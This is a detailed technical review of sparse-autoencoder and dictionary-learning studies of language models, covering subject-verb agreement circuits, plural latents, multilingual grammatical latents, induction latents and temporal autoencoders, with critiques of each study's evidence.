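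The latents with the largest effects, together with the connections between them, form what Marks and colleagues call a sparse feature circuit. To check how much of the model's behaviour a circuit $C$ accounts for, they replaced everything outside it with average values and computed its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes in the latent circuits accounted for most of the performance on sentences held out from the search. Circuits built from single coordinates, which the paper calls neurons, needed about 1,500 of them to account for half. Removing a few of the latent nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, but hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same result.

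The comparison makes the latents look somewhat better than they are, because some of the nodes are error nodes rather than latents. An error node is a whole vector, with no interpretation, that holds everything an autoencoder failed to reconstruct at one place. Deleting the error nodes for the hidden states severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers mostly handle particular words and the held-out sentences had different words.

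*RelP* (2025) also finds agreement circuits in these autoencoders, using a different method to estimate the effects of the same latents. The approach therefore does not depend on the particular estimate, but it might still depend on the dictionary, which was the same in both studies.

The advantage of latents over neurons is less certain. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites a recent result that circuits of feed-forward activations can be as sparse as circuits of latents, and captures most of Pythia-1B's agreement behaviour in a sparse circuit. The results probably differ because Marks and colleagues counted coordinates of the hidden states as neurons, rather than the units inside the feed-forward part, where the axes do have a special role.

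Marks and colleagues then interpreted the latents in a circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Some detect the number of the main subject and directly promote verbs of the matching form. A second route starts from the same latents but also uses others that detect the beginning of a phrase or clause modifying the subject, such as "near the cars" or "that the managers like". These boundary latents help carry information about the subject's number to the end of the clause, just before the verb.

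The boundary latents are the closest counterpart to Yun and colleagues' clause factors, but they divide the language differently. The circuit for prepositional phrases overlaps substantially with the one for relative clauses, so the model processes the two mostly alike, although grammar books separate them. At least in this small model, the category is the start of a phrase or clause that modifies a noun, rather than the attributive clause specifically. But the circuit behind this explanation had only 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance on these sentences.

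### Plural latents and the default singular

Jacob Solinsky and Serguei Pakhomov examined grammatical number in the same model more closely in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained new autoencoders, including one on Pythia's input embeddings, and repeated part of the analysis in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs instead of a single pair such as "has" and "have", because a latent that affects that pair might have to do with the perfect tense rather than number.

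For a pair such as "The dogs that the woman sees" and "The dog that the woman sees", they took the plural sentence and set one latent on "dogs" to the value it has on "dog". If $B$ is the preference for singular verbs, the strength of the latent is the share of the gap that this edit closes:

$$\frac{B_{\text{edited plural}}-B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}}-B_{\text{plural}}}$$

If $B$ is −2 for the plural sentence, 2 for the singular one and 0 after the edit, the strength is 0.5. They also made the opposite edit, giving a singular noun the latent's plural value. The table shows the embedding latent with the strongest effects in each model, on sentences with a relative clause after the subject:

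| Model | Plural noun given the singular value | Singular noun given the plural value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Nearly all the number latents that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in the embeddings were more active on plural nouns. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural value usually had a stronger effect than adding it. They conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, as linguists have proposed for human languages. The Llama results support this only partly, since its main latents are plural but adding them works at least as well as removing them.

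The dictionary might create some of the asymmetry. An autoencoder can activate only a limited number of latents for each vector. If singular nouns are more common than plural ones, it uses fewer latents by leaving the singular unmarked, even if the model itself treats singular and plural symmetrically.

The strengths in Pythia suggest another possible cause. Eight plural latents passed the threshold on the sentences with a relative clause. If each had a separate share in the effect, their strengths should add up to about 1. Instead, they add up to 3.6 for removing the plural value and 0.79 for adding it. Later layers may need several plural latents together, so that removing one has a large effect but adding one has little. The model would then appear to default to the singular when it only lacked some of the latents it needs for the plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that many of their latents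 overlap in direction and are probably redundant.

These results come close to confirming Zhang and colleagues' early claim, made about static vectors rather than BERT, that some inflections match groups of factors better than single factors. The plural latents in Pythia's input embeddings form a similar group, divided by meaning. One is strongest on words for people and organisations, such as "farmers" and "companies", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "screws", and a third on words to do with art, learning and faith. Gemma and Llama each have one dominant plural latent instead, even though their dictionaries were larger, so the split by meaning is not just a result of having too many latents.

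The study also found that switching on latent 961 in the fifth layer strongly promoted plural verbs. In unedited sentences, however, the latent's activation followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause, so the model was not using it to make a verb agree with the main subject. The effect of an edit can therefore be misleading on its own, because editing a latent can change the output even when that latent plays no part in the behaviour under study.

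Latent 429 in the same layer does help with agreement across intervening words. Information about the subject's number reaches it partly through the word right after the subject, such as "that". This is consistent with the boundary latents in Marks and colleagues' circuit. When the main subject is plural, latent 429 is active on every word of the clause that follows, which can interfere with agreement on the verb inside that clause. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but the plural "boys" makes the model more likely to predict a plural form. Removing latent 429 from the last word undid much of this effect.

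How the model finds the right noun remains unexplained. Attention determines where to take information from by comparing a "query" vector at one token with "key" vectors at earlier ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a latent in these vectors that marks subjects. They tested a dictionary of 1,024 latents for one important attention head by removing the latents one at a time. This weakened the link between the subject and the verb position by more than half in 11.04 percent of cases, compared with 11.62 percent when they removed random directions. The autoencoders learned latents for a noun's number but not for whether it is the subject.

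### Tense and number across languages

Factor 99 is too narrow to show whether any language model has a general direction for the past tense. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found latents in Llama 3 8B that are active on past-tense verbs in several languages, and others for plural nouns. A past-tense latent that is active in several languages cannot depend on a few English verbs from music journalism, so it is a much better candidate for the label "past tense" than factor 99.

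For their systematic evidence, they trained a separate classifier for each combination of language and grammatical property, using treebanks in 23 languages and hidden states from the model's middle layer. They picked the 32 latents with the greatest estimated effect on each classifier's output and compared these sets across languages. The overlap, measured as the latents in common divided by all the latents in either set, was as high as 50 percent, or about 21 shared latents for two sets of 32. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

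Removing every latent shared by at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average accuracy for Llama to 61 percent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64 percent, nearly as much. Brinkmann and colleagues take this as evidence that a small set of highly multilingual latents accounts for most of the effect. However, their ranking made this result more likely because it was also based on how strongly each latent affected the classifiers.

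The classifiers add up the hidden states of a whole sentence, so they can indicate that it contains a past-tense verb without identifying the verb. They are also separate from the model, so Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the model itself uses the latents by setting them to unusually high or low values during translation. They report that this changed the grammar of the output with few side effects. Masculine gender and singular number share 40.6 percent of their multilingual latents, perhaps because words such as the French "il" express both.

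### Words in syntactic positions

A list of active atoms may not show who does what in a clause. A code containing only "actor", "see" and "chef" is the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". To distinguish them, the code must also record each word's role, for example with separate atoms for "actor as subject" and "actor as object". The BERT study made no claim about such atoms.

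In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) looked for phrase and clause patterns in sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using five verbs and 77 occupations that could be subjects or objects. For three GPT-style models, they trained autoencoders on the final hidden state at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They also tested three models built to represent whole texts as vectors, including ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT.

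They then scored latents against every position-word pair, such as "actor" as subject. The score is the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence with that pair than on one without it, so guessing gives 50 percent. Ordinary TopK autoencoders averaged 94 percent for Qwen3-8B and OLMo2, 98 percent for GPT-OSS and 73 percent for ModernBERT. Autoencoders with an extra training term that tied latents to the pairs scored between 97 and nearly 100 percent.

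A latent can have a high score of this kind and still have poor precision. A given occupation is the subject of only about one sentence in 77. If a latent is active on all of those sentences and on 12 percent of the others, it scores 94 percent, but only one in ten of the sentences that activate it has the right subject.

The fixed sentence form is a larger limitation. The subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so a latent for "actor as subject" could equally be one for "actor as second word". Passive sentences would help separate word order, grammatical position and role in the event. In "the chef will be seen by the actor", for example, the actor does the seeing but comes last and is not the grammatical subject. Zhang and McCoy used passive sentences when they edited the models' activations, but not when they scored the autoencoders.

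They also propose an explanation for why such latents exist. In a tensor product representation, the model stores a word vector $f$ (the filler) and a position vector $r$ (the role), and combines them by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other:

$$h\approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens the table of products into one long list, which the matrix $W$ maps to the hidden state. "Actor as subject" shares its filler with "actor as object" and its role with "chef as subject". Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to each model and computed an autoencoder's weights from it, with one latent for each filler-role pair. These latents scored 95 percent for Qwen3-8B and above 99 percent for the other five models.

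The formula suggests a limit to what a dictionary can show about syntax. An ordinary dictionary treats the 77 subject latents as unrelated atoms, and labeling each one from its top examples would produce 77 labels. Their shared role as subjects appears only in how their directions relate to one another. A search for a single "subject" atom could therefore fail even in a model that represents subjects well.

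## Long-range dependencies

In linguistics, a long-range dependency is usually a relation between two particular words that may be far apart, such as a verb and its subject. Yun and colleagues instead use the term for BERT factors that respond to repeated text, the standard opening of a biography, or the topic of a passage.

### Four factors from layer 10

Yun and colleagues label factor 297 a "repetitive pattern detector". Two of the 20 passages printed for it repeat the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head", and another lists audio dramas whose titles differ only in the season and year. In several others, the clearest repetition is an unusual name, such as "Krivenko", the name of a television character. BERT's tokenizer splits such names into several tokens, so each new mention repeats a short sequence.

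They conclude that BERT detects two or more nearly identical vectors at this layer, regardless of what those vectors represent. Twenty passages of ordinary text are limited evidence for such a general claim. Wikipedia articles often repeat names and titles, so a factor that responds to discographies and lists of works could have many of the same top examples.

Factor 322 is labelled as the opening of a biography. Its saliency maps, made by masking words, give high weight to names, dates, careers and family relations. One sentence in the passage on the writer Marjory Stoneman Douglas contains all four: the name "marjory stoneman", the date "april 7, 1890", the family relation "the only child of", and her mother's career, "a concert violinist". The sentence also includes her parents' names, with their years of birth and death, and a place, "minneapolis, minnesota". Yun and colleagues do not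 list places among the kinds of information with high weight.

Yun and colleagues infer that the factor combines these details into one pattern. But the maps would look much the same if each detail raised the coefficient separately. Removing the dates while keeping the family relations would help decide between these explanations. They ran a similar test for consecutive adjectives but report none for this factor.

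The label is also slightly too narrow. Two of the printed passages come from the middle of a biography and describe a marriage, with a date and the names of the bride's parents. The pattern does not always cover much text, either. One passage is mostly the credits for a Lady Gaga song and ends with a single sentence introducing a baseball player, because the passages sometimes run from one article into the next.

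The other two factors represent topics. Factor 386 is labelled "war", and its passages include descriptions of a Napoleonic cavalry commander and the guns of a Russian battleship. But others describe a troopship racing another one home and the Oklahoma National Guard closing banks during the Depression, so "military" would be a better label. Factor 170 is labelled "music production". Some of its passages describe mixing or programming a song, but others are about music videos, a Rihanna concert and a Greek singer's promotional tour, so it seems to cover pop music in general.

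### Two meanings of the term

A grammatical dependency such as subject-verb agreement fails if one of its words changes, and no other word in the sentence can compensate. A topic depends much less on any single word. If someone deletes "battalion" from a passage about a soldier, "regiment" and "Victoria Cross" still mark it as military, and shuffling the sentences would not change the topic either. A factor can therefore respond to a topic without representing a relation between any two words. Repetition is closer to what linguists mean by a dependency because it requires a match between two places in the text, although the match need not be grammatical.

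BERT uses the text on both sides of a token, which also affects where these factors can be active. At the first mention of "Krivenko", BERT can already use the later mentions, and at the name that opens a biography it can use the date of birth that follows. A GPT-style model can detect the repetition only from the second mention onwards, and it cannot use the date when it processes the name. Even if it tracks the same pattern, its top-activating tokens may be different.

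### Induction

GPT-style models use repetition through a well-studied mechanism called induction. If a text contains "blackboard" and "black" appears again later, the model finds the earlier "black" and raises the probability that the token that followed it, "board", comes next. Attention heads do this by copying information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents in the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Their most detailed example, from a two-layer model, is a latent that is active when the current token has appeared earlier, followed by "board". They tried to disprove this description. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, the latent was active only where the repetition made "board" the next token, so it does not respond to repetition in general.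 It was inactive at the end of a sentence about fingernails "on a chalk", where "board" is the obvious next token but has not appeared before. It became active when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

They also wrote a simple program to find every place in a million tokens where the latent should be active. The latent was inactive at 68 of these places. They checked these by hand and found that "board" was a poor prediction, often because a different token was more likely to come next. At low activations the latent also responded to other things, although some of these were looser forms of the same pattern.

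To find more latents of this kind, Kissane and colleagues used the fact that each decoder direction $d_i$ can be cut into one piece per head. The share of latent $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\|d_{i,k}\|_2}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|_2}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the piece for head $k$. They had already identified one head in the second layer as an induction head, and 586 latents had a share of at least 0.6 from it. These made up about 5 percent of the latents in use.

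For each latent, they then took the token whose probability it raised most and sampled 200 texts containing that token. The latent should be inactive the first time a given word precedes the token, and active when that word appears again. Of the 586 candidates, 450 behaved as expected more than 60 percent of the time, compared with only 3 of 500 control latents that had little connection to the head. Kissane and colleagues call the search crude and expect both false positives and false negatives, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance.

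### What induction says about factor 297

Yun and colleagues describe factor 297 as one atom that responds to repetition regardless of what is repeated, whereas each induction latent is tied to the token it predicts. Distinguishing "board" from "room" is useful for next-token prediction, because the fact that some text is repeating does not by itself determine what comes next.

Dictionary size could explain part of the difference. The two-layer model's autoencoder had 16,384 latents. If the BERT dictionary is as small as its public viewer suggests, it might have to merge hundreds of such atoms into one that looks like a general detector.

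Kissane and colleagues also found latents in GPT-2 Small that seem closer to factor 297. Many latents in one of its early layers are active on tokens that have appeared before. Later layers use this kind of information to complete sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave a book to", where predicting "Mary" depends on detecting which name is repeated. Earlier researchers had found that a signal about the position of the repeated name helps the model make this prediction, but had not worked out what the signal was.

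Three latents with a clear effect on this prediction were active on repeated tokens that had earlier come before or after "and". To check this without relying on the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the resulting attention outputs into the original run. When they changed all the names and added text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93 percent of its preference for the correct name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43 percent. The signal evidently does not depend on which name is repeated, which supports part of Yun and colleagues' interpretation. But it reflects the name's position relative to "and", so it is much more specific than a repetition detector.

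Two induction heads in GPT-2 Small also differ in how much repeated text they need. One has an attention score of about 0.7 even when only one token matches. The other's score rises from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once two or more tokens match. When Kissane and colleagues replaced one of the matching tokens in real examples of longer matches, the second head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05. The second head responds to repeated phrases, as factor 297 appears to do.

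These experiments confirm that GPT-style models detect repetition and that sparse autoencoders can find latents for it. They don't show whether factor 297 in BERT is such a detector. The random repeated sequence would be a good test, since it contains repetition but no song titles, lists or names. If the factor has a high coefficient on the repeated sequence and a low one on a single copy, Yun and colleagues' label is right.

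Kissane and colleagues trained all their autoencoders on stretches of 128 tokens, so "long-range" here means about a paragraph, as in the BERT examples.

### Topics that last for a whole passage

The two-layer model also has a latent for text about pets, the nearest counterpart to BERT's war and music factors. Kissane and colleagues report that latents of this kind are often active on almost every token of a text. The pets latent raises the probability of words such as "dog" and "canine". When its activation is above 2, earlier words such as "dog" and "pet" account for more than 90 percent of the variation in what the attention heads contribute to it. An attention head can produce such a latent by attending to earlier words on the subject and copying information from them.

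Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that ordinary autoencoders learn too few latents like this. Many of the latents in use respond to details such as "The" at the start of a sentence. The researchers attribute this to the training method rather than to a lack of other information in language models. Training shuffles hidden states from many texts and treats each state separately, although the subject of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next.

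Their temporal autoencoder divides the dictionary into two groups. The first fifth of the latents are "high-level" and have to reconstruct the hidden state as well as they can by themselves. The remaining "low-level" latents then help to reconstruct what is left. This part of the design comes from an existing type, the Matryoshka autoencoder. The new part is an extra term in the loss, computed on $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts:

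$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ are the high-level activations for the later and earlier tokens of pair $i$, respectively, and $s$ is cosine similarity. A matching term swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens have similar high-level activations and tokens from different texts have different ones.

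Suppose there are two pairs of neighbouring tokens, one from each of two texts. If neighbours have identical codes and the codes of the two texts are at right angles, the term is $-\log\frac{e}{e+1}$, or about 0.31. If every token in both texts has the same code, the term is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The autoencoder therefore can't minimise the term by keeping its high-level latents constant across all texts.

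### Slower latents or better sorted ones?

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 20 active per token. They tested them on exam questions in many subjects, using simple classifiers to predict the subject, the question a token came from, and the token's part of speech from the latents' activations. The temporal autoencoders did clearly better than ordinary ones on the subject and the question, and about as well on part of speech.

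Predicting the question is easy for this method because the loss already trains the latents to separate tokens from different texts. Predicting the subject is more informative, since it requires the latents to be similar across different questions on, for example, European history. In Pythia, a simpler loss that only penalised changes between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 points for the subject and 10 for the question. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy on the question by 11 points but lowered it on part of speech by 10.

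They also measured how abruptly activations change. For each active latent, they took the largest change between neighbouring tokens relative to the change in the hidden state, then averaged over latents and texts. Lower values mean smoother activations:

| Model | Autoencoder | All latents | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
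| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The high-level latents are smoother than before and the low-level ones less smooth, but the smoothness of the dictionary as a whole has hardly changed. The new loss seems mainly to sort slow information into one group of latents and fast information into the other. This sorting is useful to someone looking for topics, and the temporal autoencoders still reconstruct the hidden states almost as well as the others. But the result is weaker evidence that ordinary dictionaries miss the slow information altogether.

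Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text to see how latents respond when the topic changes. The most active latents mostly switched on and off where the texts met. Some stayed active in a later, unrelated part, which may mean that the model itself keeps information about earlier text. Steering with high-level latents, which means raising their activations while the model generated text, changed the subject of the output and kept it more coherent than steering with other autoencoders' latents did. The BERT study has no such evidence for its topic factors.

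The design also assumes that meaning persists across a text and that grammar is local. Topics and parts of speech fit this assumption, but agreement across a clause does not, because it is grammatical and can span many tokens.

### What the standard loss assumes

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, turn the complaint about independent tokens into a mathematical statement. The loss for a text of $T$ tokens is a sum over tokens of squared error and a sparsity penalty $R$. In Bayesian terms, minimising it means finding the most probable codes given the hidden states. The penalty then corresponds to a prior, an assumption about the codes before seeing any data:

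$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

The prior is a product of separate terms, one per token, so it treats the codes at different tokens as independent. Every term also has the same form, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the 5th token as at the 500th.

Lubana and colleagues find that the number of dimensions needed to describe hidden states grows with position in the text. A weighted sum of the hidden states at the previous 500 tokens accounts for up to 80 percent of the variance at the current one. The researchers also prove that if hidden states vary in more directions than the number of latents allowed, even two very similar states can have different sets of active latents.

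The prior is correctly derived, but it describes what the loss rewards, and the fitted codes can still be dependent. An encoder usually gives similar codes to similar inputs, so a topic that persists in the hidden states can keep the same latent active. The pets latent came from an ordinary autoencoder. Yun and colleagues' loss also summed over separate hidden states and assumed independence, yet it produced factors for war and pop music.

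### Splitting each hidden state in two

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which writes each hidden state as

$$x_t\approx D\,(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})$$

where $D$ is the dictionary. The predictable code $z_{p,t}$ comes from an attention step that takes a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens. The novel code $z_{n,t}$ is an ordinary sparse code for whatever remains. Only the novel code is assumed to be independent from token to token. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructs hidden states about as well as standard autoencoders.

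They then separated the hidden states of each text into a slowly changing part and a rapidly changing part, with equal energy in each. To compare a code with these parts, they used a score called CKA, which is high when two sets of vectors agree about which tokens are similar:

| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder, ReLU | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Standard autoencoder, TopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
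| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

This result is the most direct evidence that standard autoencoders favour local information, though it also shows that they contain a fair amount of the slowly changing part. The predictable code's high score is less surprising, because an average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the text is about. Averaging a standard autoencoder's codes over earlier tokens in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

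The same issue affects their results on stories. In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens belonged to the same event. Standard codes showed little of this effect and tended to group tokens by word, so different occurrences of "and" had similar codes. This supports the view that the hidden states contain information about the current event. But the predictable code has no sparsity penalty, so it need not give a short list of atoms that a person could name. It therefore can't confirm the claim that single atoms represent long stretches of text.

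### Grammar over a distance

Lubana and colleagues also tested grammar directly with garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb and "the old" is its subject, but most people first read "the old man" as one phrase. They report that the predictable codes link words according to the correct structure, while codes from standard autoencoders follow the misleading one. They then made 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", and compared the average codes of the subject, verb and object. Only the predictable codes gave consistent similarities across the two kinds of sentence.

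The comparison between subject and verb can't show that the model found the correct structure. Gemma processes "The old man" before it reaches "the boat", so its codes for "The old man" would be the same if the sentence continued with "walked home". Only codes at later tokens can reflect the correction. The subject and verb are also adjacent, so the example tests ambiguity more than distance.

Agreement across a clause is better evidence for long-range dependencies as linguists use the term. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a plural latent that helps Pythia-70M with this agreement, using an ordinary sparse autoencoder with no loss or architecture designed for long contexts. Yun and colleagues never tested their high-level factors on agreement.
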